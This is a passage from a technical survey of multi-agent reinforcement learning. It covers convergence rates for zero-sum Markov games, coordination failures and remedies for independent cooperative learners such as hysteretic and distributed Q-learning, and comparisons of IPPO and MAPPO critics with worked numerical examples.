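1. It draws an action from its policy in the current state s and observes its own payoff and the next state s′. Player two reverses the sign of its payoff to get player one's reward r.
2. It computes the target Y = (1 − γ)r + γw(s′). This is called a temporal-difference target because it combines one observed reward with an estimate of everything that follows.
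3. It compares Y with w(s). If Y is higher, the action went better than expected for player one and worse for player two. The player scales this difference and divides it by the probability of the action it took, to get an unbiased gradient estimate.
4. It updates its policy in s with this estimate. A log-barrier keeps the policy away from zero probabilities, and a floor h sets a minimum for every action.
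5. It moves z(s) a fraction κ of the way towards Y.

With γ = 0.9, w(s) = 0.5, a reward of 1 and w(s′) = 0.6, the target is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.64. This is 0.14 above w(s), so the result is better than expected for player one.

At the end of the cover, the player updates the slow values and the temperature:

w(s) ← w(s) + β · clip(z(s) − w(s), −τ, τ)

τ ← τ · [1 − kβ · τ / max(τ, D)]

Here D is the largest difference between z and w over all states, and k = 1/(2/(1 − γ) + 2√(A + B)), where A and B are the players' numbers of actions. Clipping limits how far a value can move. If z(s) − w(s) is 0.2 and τ is 0.05, the value moves by only β × 0.05. If D is also 0.2, the temperature falls at a quarter of its normal speed, which gives the values time to catch up.

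As τ falls, the player also reduces its exploration floor and step sizes. It reduces the policy steps faster than κ, and β fastest of all, so each quantity changes slowly relative to the quantities that track it.

The convergence rate follows from how fast the temperature τ falls. Once τ is small, β is proportional to τ⁴, so each cover lowers τ by an amount proportional to τ⁵, and reaching temperature τ takes on the order of 1/τ⁴ covers. The duality gap is at most proportional to τ, up to logarithmic factors, so it shrinks at least as fast as t^(−1/4), up to the same factors. The lower bound for one-state games, which are a special case, has the same exponent.

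ARTD needs no agreed roles, shared random bits or knowledge of L. But each player has to know how many actions the other has, because the step sizes depend on A + B, and both have to start from the same values. Because they see the same states and exactly opposite payoffs, they then compute identical z, w and τ without communicating, so their local games stay zero-sum. If a system added separate noise to each player's payoff, their values would no longer match and the proof would not apply.

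Zhang also proves that ARTD is rational, but gives no rate for learning the best response. The main text reports no experiments and does not specify the small constant c that scales all the step sizes. Suppose c = 0.1, γ = 0.9, each player has two actions, and the other unspecified constants and logarithms equal 1. The temperature must then fall to 0.0025 before the bound on the gap, which can be at most 10, drops below 1. Even if all states have equal values, this takes about a billion covers. ARTD may do much better in a particular game, but the theorem alone is a poor basis for planning a training run.

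### Comparing the rates

The table follows Zhang's comparison, which converts the result of Wei and colleagues from distances between policies into duality gaps.

| Method | Rate | Factor in rounds for half the gap | Guarantee | Reachability assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | t^(−1/8) | 256 | final policies, high probability | bounded travel times, with a known bound |
| Chen and colleagues, 2024 | t^(−1/8) | 256 | final policies, on average | all states keep recurring, without a fixed rhythm, under every pair of deterministic policies |
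| Cai and colleagues | t^(−1/(9+ν)) | just over 512 | all rounds, high probability | bounded travel times |
| Zhang | t^(−1/4) | 16 | all rounds, high probability | bounded travel times |

The methods of Wei and colleagues and of Chen and colleagues also require choosing parameters to suit a planned number of samples or a target accuracy, while the other two methods can run indefinitely.

The constants depend strongly on the discount factor γ. In Zhang's bound, the gap is proportional to (1 − γ)^(−9/4). Moving from γ = 0.9 to γ = 0.99 makes the players look about ten times as far ahead and multiplies the number of rounds needed to reach the same gap by a billion.

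### Are all states really reachable?

"Bounded travel times" means that, whatever fixed policies the players use, the expected time to get from any state to any other is at most L. Many simple games violate this condition. In the version of matching pennies with low and high stakes, the next round has high stakes only if player two just showed heads. If player two always shows tails, the players never reach the high-stakes state, so L is infinite even if the game never ends. The same happens in any game where a player can prevent a state from ever being reached, for example by locking a door or staying at home.

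If even one state is unreachable in ARTD, the cover never ends, so the values and the temperature stop changing. The players keep updating their policies, but for the old local games.

A finite L can still be too large. Suppose the players reach a state only after the environment flips 20 heads in a row, and any tails sends them back to the start. The expected travel time is then about two million rounds. The number of rounds needed under Zhang's bound grows in proportion to L + 1. The number of states enters the bound only through logarithms, apart from its effect on L.

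Chen and colleagues (2023) make the weaker assumption that at least one pair of policies keeps returning to every state, without a fixed period. Since a softmax gives every action a positive probability, the players then reach every state eventually, but this may take very long. If a door opens only after both players push three times in a row, and each pushes 5% of the time, only about one attempt in 64 million succeeds. Chen and colleagues show by example that such delays can grow without limit as exploration shrinks, so a better proof would not remove them.

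In a simulator, the designer can add random restarts. With 20 states and a 1% chance after each round of moving to a uniformly random state, L is at most 2,000. An L of 2,000 multiplies Zhang's bound on the gap by about 7, while the factor L³ in the bound of Cai and colleagues with ν = 1 would be eight billion. If the designer treats the restarts as part of the rules, Zhang's theorem applies, but to an altered game. The players can instead compute Y from the state that the original game would have produced before restarting. They then learn the original game, but the theorem no longer applies as stated because it assumes one unbroken trajectory.

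Cai and colleagues also have a version for games without a reachability assumption. It guarantees that the average duality gap over all rounds so far shrinks at a rate of t^(−1/10), where each round's gap is that of the current state's local game, assuming equilibrium play afterwards. They call this path convergence. The players therefore play close to equilibrium in the states they visit often. Their policies in rarely visited states may remain poor, and a new opponent could exploit this by steering the game there.

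### Choosing a method

If only the finished policies matter, V-learning is usually the best choice for games with a fixed number of steps. It needs no reachability assumption and, in zero-sum games, no shared random bits, but the players have to replay their stored policies.

Two-timescale policy gradient suits a designer who wants one robust policy, can assign the fast and slow roles, and can start episodes in any state. It stores one parameter vector per player, and the policy it produces depends only on the current state. It suits poorly a setting where both players earn real money while they learn, because the fast player remains exploitable.

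If both players' current policies must approach equilibrium, ARTD has the fastest rate in the table and the fewest settings to agree on. It is worth trying in small games where the players visit every state often. If a player can avoid some states and the game can't be restarted, Cai and colleagues' path-convergent algorithm is safer, as long as its weaker guarantee is enough.

These theorems all assume a finite game with a separate policy for every state, so they do not cover neural networks. With neural networks, the designer has to measure whether the players are converging.

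### What to log

The most useful measurement is the duality gap of the current policies, since average rewards can be the same far from equilibrium as at equilibrium. At regular checkpoints, the designer freezes a copy of each policy in turn and trains a new player against it. The designer then estimates the gap by adding up how much each new player gains over the player it replaces. This estimate is usually too low because the new players may not find the best response. Training stays independent as long as neither the results nor the new players' data influence the learners.

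The designer should measure the gap of the averaged policies in the same way, and state how the averaging works. Logging visits requires only a counter per state. The states with the fewest visits in the latest block of rounds are the ones the players neglect, and the longest interval between two visits to a state is a rough estimate of L for the policies in use.

| Gap of current policies | Gap of averaged policies | Visits | Likely cause | What to try |
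|---|---|---|---|---|
| falling | falling | all states | convergence | continue |
| flat or rising | falling | all states | cycling | use the average, or an optimistic or regularised method |
| flat | flat | all states | smoothing bias or too much exploration | lower the temperature or the exploration share gradually |
| flat | flat | some states rare | poor coverage | random starts or restarts |

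## Training independent learners that share a goal

In zero-sum games, the main difficulty is keeping the players' policies from cycling. Players that all receive the same reward have no conflicting interests to cause such cycles, and at least one joint policy is best for everyone. But independent learners often settle on a worse joint policy that no player can improve by changing only its own policy.

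*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning: Independent vs. Cooperative Agents* (Tan, 1993) is an early comparison of independent and cooperating learners. Simulated hunters chased randomly moving prey on a grid, and each hunter used Q-learning. A Q-learner keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the future reward for each action a in each state s. After every action, it moves the estimate for that state and action a fraction of the way towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the next state.

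Tan reports that when one hunter could catch a prey alone, hunters that shared episodes or policies learned faster, but independent hunters eventually did as well. When a catch took two hunters, those that could sense their partners often learned slowly at first but then did much better than independent hunters. This is weak evidence about the effect of hidden actions, because the independent hunters saw only the nearest prey within a limited visual field and so also lacked part of the state.

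Claus and Boutilier (1998) avoided this complication in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* by using one-state games. They compared independent learners with joint-action learners, which see their partner's actions and estimate a value for each combination of actions. In a game where two players earn 10 if they choose the same action and nothing otherwise, both types soon coordinated, and the joint-action learners were only slightly faster. To choose its own action, a joint-action learner averages its values over the partner's past actions, and the result is close to what an independent learner estimates directly.

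### The climbing game

Claus and Boutilier also introduced the climbing game, in which this averaging misleads both types of learner. Both players receive the reward in the table.

| | Player two plays a | Player two plays b | Player two plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player one plays a | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Player one plays b | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Player one plays c | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best outcome is 11, when both play a. Early in training, however, each player faces a partner that is exploring. Against a uniformly random partner, player one's actions average:

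- a: (11 − 30 + 0)/3 = −6.3
- b: (−30 + 7 + 6)/3 = −5.7
- c: (0 + 0 + 5)/3 = 1.7

Action a is part of the best outcome but looks worst to player one. Player two's average rewards for a, b and c are −6.3, −7.7 and 3.7, so both players move towards c. A joint-action learner may know that the pair (a, a) gives a reward of 11, but its average for a is still −6.3. Claus and Boutilier therefore suggest that joint-action learners explore optimistically, favouring actions that could bring a high reward if the partner chooses the right action. If the partner plays a with probability p and splits the rest equally between b and c, a is player one's best action only when p is above 61%.

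Once both players mostly play c, player one switches to b, which raises the reward from 5 to 6. Player two then does the same, which raises it to 7. They stop there because if only one of them switches to a, the reward falls to −30. In *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012) ran ordinary independent Q-learning on this game 500 times. Even with exploration settings tuned to the game, only 16% of the runs ended at (a, a).

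### Five coordination problems

Matignon and colleagues identify five problems behind such failures. A designer who can freeze policies and switch off exploration for short tests can tell these problems apart in a training log.

| Problem | Cause | Sign in a training log |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto selection | several joint policies are equally good, but parts of different ones do not fit together | repeated runs settle on different pairs of actions, or players rate two actions almost equally and keep mismatching them |
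| Non-stationarity | partners change their policies | the average reward for the same state and action drifts, and the drift stops when the partners' policies are frozen |
| Stochasticity | the game has random rewards or transitions | outcomes still vary when every player repeats a fixed action in the same state |
| Alter-exploration | partners try random actions | rewards drop in a steady share of rounds, and the drops stop when exploration is off |
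| Shadowed equilibrium | one player's mistake costs far more at the best outcome than at a worse one | the reward is steady but below an earlier peak, and the action that earned the peak has a very low average |

The penalty game illustrates Pareto selection. Each player earns 10 at (a, a) or (c, c), 2 at (b, b), a penalty k at (a, c) or (c, a), and 0 otherwise. If one player learns a and the other learns c, both receive k, even though each action is part of a best outcome. With k = −100, the game also has shadowed equilibria. Against a partner that picks actions uniformly at random, a and c average −30, while b averages 0.7.

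Alter-exploration gets worse as the number of players grows. If each of n players explores with probability ε, at least one explores with probability 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 5%, this is about 10% with two players and 40% with ten. A player that mistakes these random actions for a change of policy may abandon a good policy and so disturb the others. Matignon and colleagues usually keep the probability that at least one player explores near 10%, which allows ten players about 1% each.

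### Remedies that use only private records

In distributed Q-learning, which Lauer and Riedmiller published in 2000, players are completely optimistic. A player starts every estimate at the lowest possible reward, raises it whenever the action does better than the estimate, and never lowers it. In the climbing game, player one's estimates reach 11, 7 and 5, and player two's reach 11, 7 and 6. Both therefore choose a, and low rewards caused by a partner's exploration cannot change their choice.

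Another rule, for Pareto selection, is that a player switches only when some other action has a higher estimate than its current one. If (a, a) is the first pair in the penalty game to give a reward of 10, both players switch to a then and stay there even if (c, c) later gives 10 too. They can do this without communicating because they receive the same reward at the same time.

The method provably finds an optimal joint policy in deterministic games with a shared reward, but noise can make it fail. If (b, b) in the climbing game gives a reward of 14 or 0 with equal probability instead of 7, each player records 14 for b and prefers it to a. In tests by Matignon and colleagues, this change reduced the success rate from 100% to 7%.

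Hysteretic Q-learning is less extreme. It uses a learning rate α for good news and a smaller rate β for bad news:

y = r + γ · max over u of Q(s′, u)

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [y − Q(s, a)] if y ≥ Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + β · [y − Q(s, a)] if y < Q(s, a)

Setting β = α gives ordinary Q-learning, and with β = 0 a player never lowers an estimate.

The climbing game has one state and no future rewards to estimate, so y is just the reward r. Take α = 0.1 and β = 0.01, and start the estimate for a at 0. A reward of 11 raises it to 1.1, and a reward of −30 then lowers it to 0.79. With β = 0.1, it would have dropped to −2.01. Against a random partner, the estimate settles near the value at which upward and downward steps balance:

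0.1 × (11 − Q) = 0.01 × (Q + 30) + 0.01 × Q,

which gives Q = 6.7. The same calculation for the other actions gives:

| Action | Player one, ordinary | Player one, hysteretic | Player two, ordinary | Player two, hysteretic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | −6.3 | 6.7 | −6.3 | 6.7 |
| b | −5.7 | 4.8 | −7.7 | 3.3 |
| c | 1.7 | 4.2 | 3.7 | 5.4 |

Both players now prefer a, and in the tests by Matignon and colleagues all 500 runs ended at (a, a). But player two prefers a to c only if β is less than one seventh of α.

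A small β makes learners overestimate noisy rewards. If both players settle on b in the version that pays 14 or 0, their estimates for b approach 12.7 instead of the true average of 7. This is more than the 11 they could earn with a, so they keep playing b. To bring the estimate below 11, β would have to be more than 0.27 times α, but then the estimate for a would fall too low while the partner explores, so no fixed ratio avoids both errors. Hysteretic learners succeeded in 82% of runs of this version, and in none when all nine rewards were noisy.

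Lenient learning, which Panait, Sullivan and Luke proposed in 2006, reduces the player's optimism over time. Each action has a temperature that falls every time the player chooses it. The player mostly ignores low rewards for an action while its temperature is high, and gives them more weight as it falls. Penalties from early exploration therefore have little effect on the player's estimates, and the estimate for a noisy action can later fall to its true average. However, the designer has to tune the schedules for leniency and exploration together. If leniency fades while partners are still exploring heavily, penalties from that exploration will lower the player's estimates.

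Matignon and colleagues left lenient learning out of their tests because it was too hard to tune, and in 2012 they described it as a method for one-state games only. *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* (Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel, 2021) lists it among methods for games with several states.

The best performer in the one-state tests was recursive FMQ, short for frequency maximum Q-value. A player records the average reward and the highest reward of each action, and how often the action earns its highest reward. If that frequency is F, it rates the action at

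(1 − F) × average + F × highest.

When both play b in the noisy version, the rating for b is 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 14 = 10.5, just below the 11 for a. The method succeeded in every run of this version and in 58% of runs with nine noisy rewards. But if the reward for (b, b) were 16 or −2, its average would still be 7, while the rating for b would be 11.5, above the 11 for a.

The table summarises how Matignon and colleagues rate the methods they tested, apart from one designed mainly for competitive games.

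| Method | Pareto selection | Shadowed equilibria | Noise | Partners' exploration | Several states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | if exploration declines at the right speed | no | mild only | sensitive | yes |
| Distributed | yes | yes | no | robust | yes |
| Hysteretic | if exploration declines at the right speed | yes | mild only | sensitive | yes |
| Recursive FMQ | yes | yes | mild only | mostly robust | no |

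The right rate for lowering the temperature is hard to find. In the penalty game with k = −100, ordinary Q-learners chose actions by a softmax whose temperature started at 5,000 and was multiplied by a constant factor each round. They reached a best outcome in 97% of runs with a factor of 0.997, but only 62% with 0.99 and 73% with 0.998. At 0.998, the temperature was still about 12 after all 3,000 rounds, so a difference of 10 in reward had only a modest effect on the players' choices.

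Results were mixed in games with several states. In a noisy six-state game with a penalty of −100, hysteretic learners found the best policy in 39% of runs and ordinary Q-learners in 12%. But ordinary Q-learning did fairly well at controlling 270 simulated actuators that moved an object across a surface. After 300 trials, the object took about 20 steps to reach the goal, while the minimum without noise is three. At most 16 actuators affect the object at once, so the number of players that interact matters more than the total.

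### Climbing a common function

According to Yongacoglu and colleagues, distributed Q-learning is the only one of these Q-learning methods with a formal guarantee of reaching the team optimum. Weaker guarantees cover a broader class of games, called Markov potential games. In these, a single function Φ, the potential, measures what every player gains by changing its own policy:

Φ(s, π_i′, π_−i) − Φ(s, π_i, π_−i) = V_i(s, π_i′, π_−i) − V_i(s, π_i, π_−i)

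for every player i, every starting state s and all policies. Here π_−i stands for the policies of everyone except player i. If all players receive the same reward, their common value is the potential. Players can also have different rewards, as long as the difference between V_i and Φ does not depend on player i's own policy.

The definition requires a potential for long-run values, so a potential for the immediate rewards in each state is not enough. Suppose two players show coins and then enter a state that gives player one a reward of +1 if the coins matched and −1 otherwise, while player two receives the opposite. The immediate rewards never depend on the current actions, so any constant is a potential for each state alone. But the whole game is matching pennies, which has no potential.

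In a Markov potential game, the gradient of V_i with respect to player i's own parameters equals the gradient of Φ with respect to those parameters, because the difference between V_i and Φ does not depend on them. The players' separate gradients are therefore the components of the full gradient of Φ. If all players take small steps of the same size, they perform gradient ascent on Φ without being given Φ. Each player can estimate its gradient from its private trajectories with REINFORCE.

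Gradient ascent stops when no player can improve by changing its own policy. If every state has a positive probability of being the starting state, the resulting policies form a Nash equilibrium, though not necessarily the best one. In the climbing game, Φ is the expected reward. From uniformly random policies, exact gradient steps lead first towards (c, c) and then to (b, b), which is a local peak. If both players shifted from b to a at the same rate, their expected reward would fall to −10.5 halfway, so small upward steps cannot take them to (a, a), where the reward is 11.

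Maheshwari and colleagues use a different rule to reach equilibria in Markov potential games. Each player updates its estimates quickly and moves its policy slowly towards the action with the highest estimate, while always mixing in some random play. Although the players use only their private records, their policies approach the set of Nash equilibria with probability 1. Players can use different step sizes if the ratios between them stay bounded, but every player's policy must change more slowly than everyone's estimates. The theorem gives no convergence rate. It also does not guarantee the best equilibrium because, as Maheshwari and colleagues explain, Φ can have several peaks, and standard tools for finding the highest one require a model of the game and central coordination.

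### Freezing policies in phases

None of the Q-learning remedies removes non-stationarity itself. Arslan and Yüksel's decentralised Q-learning does so for long stretches, as Yongacoglu and colleagues describe:

1. Each player chooses a deterministic baseline policy and follows it for a long phase, apart from a small share of random actions.
2. Nobody changes policy during the phase, so each player faces an ordinary single-player problem, and its Q-learning estimates converge.
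3. At the end of the phase, a player keeps its baseline if the estimates show that it is a best response. Otherwise, it switches to a best response with probability 1 − λ and keeps the old policy with probability λ.
4. All players reset their estimates and start the next phase together.

As in regret testing, the common timetable is a form of coordination. The delay in step 3 prevents endless mismatches. Suppose two players want to match, but one starts at left and the other at right. If both always switch, they mismatch forever. With λ = 1/2, there is a 1/2 chance in each phase that exactly one of them switches, so they match after two phases on average.

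The method leads to an equilibrium in every game with a shared reward, and more generally in weakly acyclic games. But the equilibrium can be far worse than the best joint policy. In the climbing game with λ = 1/2, accurate estimates and a uniformly random starting pair, the players end at (a, a) with probability 1/3 and at (b, b) with probability 2/3.

Yongacoglu and colleagues extended the method to reach the team optimum. At the end of each phase, a player scores its current policy by adding up its estimated values over all states, then compares that score with its best from a window of recent phases. If the current score is about as good, the player tries a random policy with a tiny probability γ (not the discount factor here). If it is clearly worse, the player does so with a much larger probability κ. In the climbing game, players that have visited (a, a) would therefore find a payoff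 of 7 unsatisfactory and keep searching.

For any ε, the players eventually follow a best joint policy with probability at least 1 − ε, if γ is small enough and the window and phases are long enough. They never settle completely, because they keep experimenting. The theorem also requires that every state be reachable from every other through some sequence of joint actions.

The proof relies on random search, so the guarantee weakens quickly as games grow. Ignoring errors in the scores, the players spend at least a share p/(p + Σγ) of phases at the optimum. Here Σγ is the sum of the players' γ values, and p is the product over players of κ divided by the player's number of deterministic policies. In the climbing game, with κ close to 1 and γ = 0.001, this lower bound is 98%. In a two-player game with ten states and three actions, each player has 59,049 deterministic policies. Random search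 would take about 3.5 billion phases on average to find a unique best pair, and γ would have to be about 3 × 10⁻¹² to keep the bound at 98%.

Yongacoglu and colleagues simulated a much smaller game with 16 joint deterministic policies, using phases of 5,000 to 10,000 rounds. With γ = 0.001, the players followed the best policy more than 90% of the time.

A designer who knows roughly what score counts as good can give the players a fixed threshold, such as 9 in the climbing game, instead of a window. If every best joint policy scores above the threshold and every other joint policy scores below it, the players can converge to a best policy with probability 1. This requires that satisfied players experiment less and less and that the phases be long enough.

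### When players barely affect each other

In *Approximate Global Convergence of Independent Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024) ask how much independent learners lose if they interact only weakly. Each player sees only its own local state and actions, and a reward between 0 and 1 that depends only on these. The team's reward is the sum of the players' rewards.

Players influence one another only through transitions, and the dependence level E measures how strong this influence is. E is the distance between the true transition probabilities and those of the closest model in which each player's local state evolves separately. This distance is the largest difference between the two models' probabilities for any event, over all global states and joint actions.

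After K steps of independent Q-learning, the gap to the best joint policy is at most a term that shrinks like 1/√K, apart from logarithmic factors, plus

8nγE/(1 − γ)³,

where n is the number of players and γ is again the discount factor. For an actor-critic method, the exponent is 4. The first term shrinks as fast as it would for a single learner, but more data does not reduce the second.

The team can earn at most n/(1 − γ), so the Q-learning bound is informative only if E is below (1 − γ)²/(8γ). This threshold is 0.06 for γ = 0.5 and 0.0014 for γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.9 and E = 0.0001, the bound's second term is about 7% of the most the team can earn. Because E is a maximum, a single state in which one player controls another's next move can make the bound useless, even if the players rarely visit that state.

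The dependence level can still help decide which players should share information. Jin, Chen and colleagues tested three ways of pairing two players out of three, with dependence levels of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875. The pairing with the lowest level earned the most reward. The bound is uninformative for these cases unless γ is below about 0.17.

If rewards also depend on joint actions, the bound needs another term for the error in approximating the true reward with a sum of separate rewards. In the climbing game, any such sum is off by at least 19.5 for some pair of actions, so the bound would be large even if the transitions had a low dependence level.

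### Picking a remedy

The tests and results above suggest the following order:

1. Freeze all policies, switch off exploration and repeat the same joint actions in the same states. If the outcomes never vary, use distributed Q-learning.
2. If outcomes vary and the game has one state, try recursive FMQ.
3. If the game has several states and a mismatch costs little, start with ordinary Q-learning or policy gradients. Reduce exploration slowly, and compare several schedules.
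4. If a mismatch is expensive, use hysteretic Q-learning with β at about a tenth of α. Then compare each player's estimates with the average reward that the frozen policies actually earn. If the estimates are much too high, raise β or try lenient learning.
5. If the players have only a few deterministic policies and the application needs a guarantee, use frozen phases with a score window or a threshold.
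6. If the players hardly affect each other's transitions or rewards, ordinary independent Q-learning may be enough. Estimate E before relying on the bound.

In steps 2 to 4, the total probability of exploration should stay near 10% as the number of players grows.

Training several times from different random seeds can also help. Because the players share a reward, the designer can compare finished runs by their average reward and keep the best. If one run of ordinary Q-learning has a 16% chance of finding the best outcome of the climbing game, ten runs have an 83% chance of finding it at least once. All players must then load their policies from the same run, because policies from different runs may not coordinate well.

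## Deciding between independent and centralised training for neural-network players

Most of the methods for shared goals keep a separate estimate for every state and action. Many games have too many states for this, so designers use neural networks and must decide what information those networks may learn from. They usually choose between independent PPO (IPPO) and MAPPO, its CTDE counterpart.

### One update, two critics

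Both methods change the policy in the same way. After a batch of episodes, a player computes an advantage for each action it took, which estimates how much better that action turned out than the player's usual play. It then adjusts its policy to increase the average of

min(w · advantage, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · advantage),

where w is the action's new probability divided by its old one. With ε = 0.2, if an action has a positive advantage and a probability of 0.5, raising its probability beyond 0.6 brings no further gain.

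The advantage depends on the critic V. Each step has an error

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now),

and the advantage adds up the current and later errors, giving later ones less weight. In IPPO, V takes the player's own observation as input. In MAPPO, it takes the global state or everyone's observations joined together. Bhustali, Morato and colleagues (2026), in *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning*, give the two methods the same policy objective and distinguish them by this value function. A central critic can also have a separate output for each player, as in the power-market simulations of *EU-ETS under attack?* (2026).

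Suppose two warehouse robots share a reward. Robot one lifts a shelf or waits, each with probability 1/2. Robot two blocks the aisle half the time, but robot one cannot see this. The episode ends after one step, so the advantage is the reward minus V, the critic's estimate of the expected reward. A local critic learns the overall average, 5. A central critic learns 8 for a free aisle and 2 for a blocked one.

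| Aisle | Robot one's action | Reward | Advantage in IPPO | Advantage in MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| free | lift | 9 | +4 | +1 |
| free | wait | 7 | +2 | −1 |
| blocked | lift | 3 | −2 | +1 |
| blocked | wait | 1 | −4 | −1 |

Lifting earns 2 more than waiting in both cases. But after waiting in a free aisle, IPPO makes waiting more likely, because the reward of 7 is above the average of 5. Over many episodes such errors cancel out, and both methods favour lifting equally. IPPO's gradient estimates are noisier, however. They are either 8 or −4, with a standard deviation of 6 around the true value of 2, while MAPPO's are always 2.

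### What a central critic can and cannot improve

Reducing noise in this way does not change where the players are heading. Chen, Liu and Amato (2026), in *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration*, give a short proof for teams of language models, and it applies to any policy gradient. If a player subtracts a number b that does not depend on the current actions, the expected gradient changes by

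b · Σ_a π(a) ∇ log π(a) = b · ∇ Σ_a π(a) = 0,

because the probabilities always add up to 1. A central critic that only supplies b therefore cannot lead players out of the climbing game's trap at (b, b). The critic also supplies V(next), however, and errors in that term can push the gradient in the wrong direction.

A central critic also cannot supply a policy with information that its player lacks. If lifting in a blocked aisle earned 1 and waiting there earned 3, the central critic would correctly favour lifting when the aisle is free and waiting when it is blocked. But robot one has the same observation in both cases, so the two corrections would cancel. It would average 5 whatever it did, while a robot that could see the aisle would average 6.

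Credit assignment is another problem that a central critic only partly solves. With a shared reward, MAPPO gives all players the same advantage at a given step, so a robot that stood idle gets as much credit as the one that made the delivery. COMA, another CTDE method, uses a critic that also receives the players' actions. For each player, it compares the estimated value of the team's actions with the average value if that player's action were resampled from its policy and the others' actions stayed the same.

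A critic that receives every player's action can make learning noisier. This is easy to calculate in a game from *Centralized Adaptive Sampling for Reliable Co-Training of Independent Multi-Agent Policies* (Corrado and Hanna, 2025). A player earns 12 if both play A, 0 if only it plays A, 6 if only it plays B, and 2 if both play B. If both players choose each action half the time, a local critic that estimates the average reward of each action learns 6 for A and 4 for B. After subtracting the overall average of 5, every gradient estimate is 2. A critic that receives both actions learns a separate value for each of the four pairs, and the estimates become 14, −10, −2 and 6. Their average is still 2, but their standard deviation rises from 0 to 8.9.

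The joint critic does better when the partner changes. If the partner starts playing B 90% of the time, A is worth only 1.2 and B is worth 2.4. The local critic still rates A higher until it has relearned both values, while the joint critic's four values remain correct. *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) therefore describes the choice as a trade-off between bias and variance, with neither type of critic expected to be better in every case.

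*On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds that central critics make policy gradients noisier, while local critics have to learn from noisier targets. Adding players makes both problems worse. The paper also notes that critics that receive only the state are inherently biased. Such a critic assigns one value to each state, even though players who reach that state with different memories may act differently afterwards.

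IPPO and MAPPO differ less than this contrast suggests, because neither critic receives the current actions. In Corrado and Hanna's one-state game, both would learn V = 5 and make the same updates from the same data. For this reason, they class MAPPO as an independent algorithm, using the word much more loosely than the observation model allows.

With either method, a small batch can also push the players towards the wrong action. If each of the two players chooses A or B with equal probability, 32% of batches of four rounds never contain (A, A). Every reward for A in such a batch is 0, so B looks better to both players, even though their expected gradients favour A. With 16 rounds, this happens in only 1% of batches. Corrado and Hanna's remedy, CoSER, chooses the players' training actions centrally and favours joint actions that have come up too rarely. It increased the probability of reaching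 an optimal joint policy by 10% to 20%. Central information helps here by determining which actions to sample, and a better critic would not replace it.

### The 2020 StarCraft result and later tests

In 2020, many researchers expected the extra information to give central critics a clear advantage. *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* (Schroeder de Witt, Gupta et al., 2020) tested this on 16 battle maps from StarCraft II. Each player controls one unit, sees only that unit's surroundings and receives the team's reward. The opponent is the game's built-in AI at its hardest level.

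| Map | IPPO, median win rate | MAPPO, median win rate |
|---|---|---|
| corridor | 80% | 0% |
| 6h vs 8z | 60% | 9% |
| 3s5z vs 3s6z | 90% | 80% |
| 3m | 100% | 99.9% |
| 2m vs 1z | 100% | 100% |

These results are after 10 million steps. On the first three maps, IPPO also beat QMIX, a CTDE method that combines the players' separate value estimates into a team value.

The MAPPO figures come from another group's paper, so differences in code or tuning could explain part of the gap. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues also replaced the local critics in their own program with critics that received the full state, and performance was substantially worse on a selection of hard maps. But they list tuned settings for each map only for IPPO, and they do not report the number of seeds.

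The IPPO players also shared one policy network and one critic network, so they fail the audit for independence. The study is good evidence that a critic with local input can be enough, but it does not show that players with separate networks, learning only from their private trajectories, would have won as often.

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggest that IPPO succeeds because PPO's clipping exposes partners to less abrupt changes. Without policy clipping, performance was poor on all six maps they tested, and lowering the learning rate did not make up for it. They also report that IPPO failed in a stag-hunt game with penalties for failed coordination, so its success in StarCraft does not mean that shadowed equilibria are harmless.

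Some later tests on other tasks have favoured IPPO and others MAPPO. Cardei, Landers and Doryab (2026), in *Coordination Matters*, compared the two methods with five seeds in two established environments. In a small simulated warehouse with four robots, IPPO made 2.7 deliveries per episode and MAPPO made 0.12. In a foraging game where some food takes several players to collect, the methods did similarly well when three players saw everything, but MAPPO earned more reward and collected food faster when the players saw only part of the game.

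The warehouse result also shows the risk of judging coordination by one measure. MAPPO's robots hardly ever blocked one another, but only because they did so little, so a designer who looked only at collisions would have chosen the worse team.

Teams with similar total rewards can also differ greatly in how well they coordinate. Cardei and colleagues made 276 comparisons between pairs of methods in a task-allocation game, and in 121 the rewards differed by at most 1%. In 38 of those 121, one team lost at least twice as many chances to act as the other because several players had picked the same task. In the two-player foraging game with full observation, independent Q-learning scored 0.994 and MAPPO scored 0.984, but the independent players had 65% fewer failed attempts to collect food.

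### The price of decentralisation in maintenance

None of these studies measures how far both methods fall short of the best possible central control. Bhustali and colleagues could calculate this gap because they used small systems with four deteriorating components. Each component has its own player, who can inspect it, repair it or do nothing. The system works as long as at least k components work.

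They first used a planning algorithm to find a nearly optimal central policy. Then they trained each learning method with ten seeds and measured how much more its policies cost than the central policy. The table gives the extra cost of each method's best run. In DCMAC, the players see all information even during play but choose their actions separately.

| Components needed | IPPO | MAPPO | DCMAC | Best rule of thumb |
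|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 22% |
| 3 of 4 | 2.2% | 2.1% | 2.4% | 18% |
| 2 of 4 | 5.3% | 6.8% | 4.2% | 15% |
| 1 of 4 | 8.6% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 39% |

Averaged over all the decentralised methods, the extra cost rises from 0.3% when every component must work to 10.3% when only one must. Bhustali and colleagues call this the "price of decentralisation", but little of it comes from independent training. IPPO and MAPPO are within 1.5 percentage points of each other in every system, and each does better in some. Even DCMAC has most of this extra cost, so the players' lack of information cannot be the only cause.

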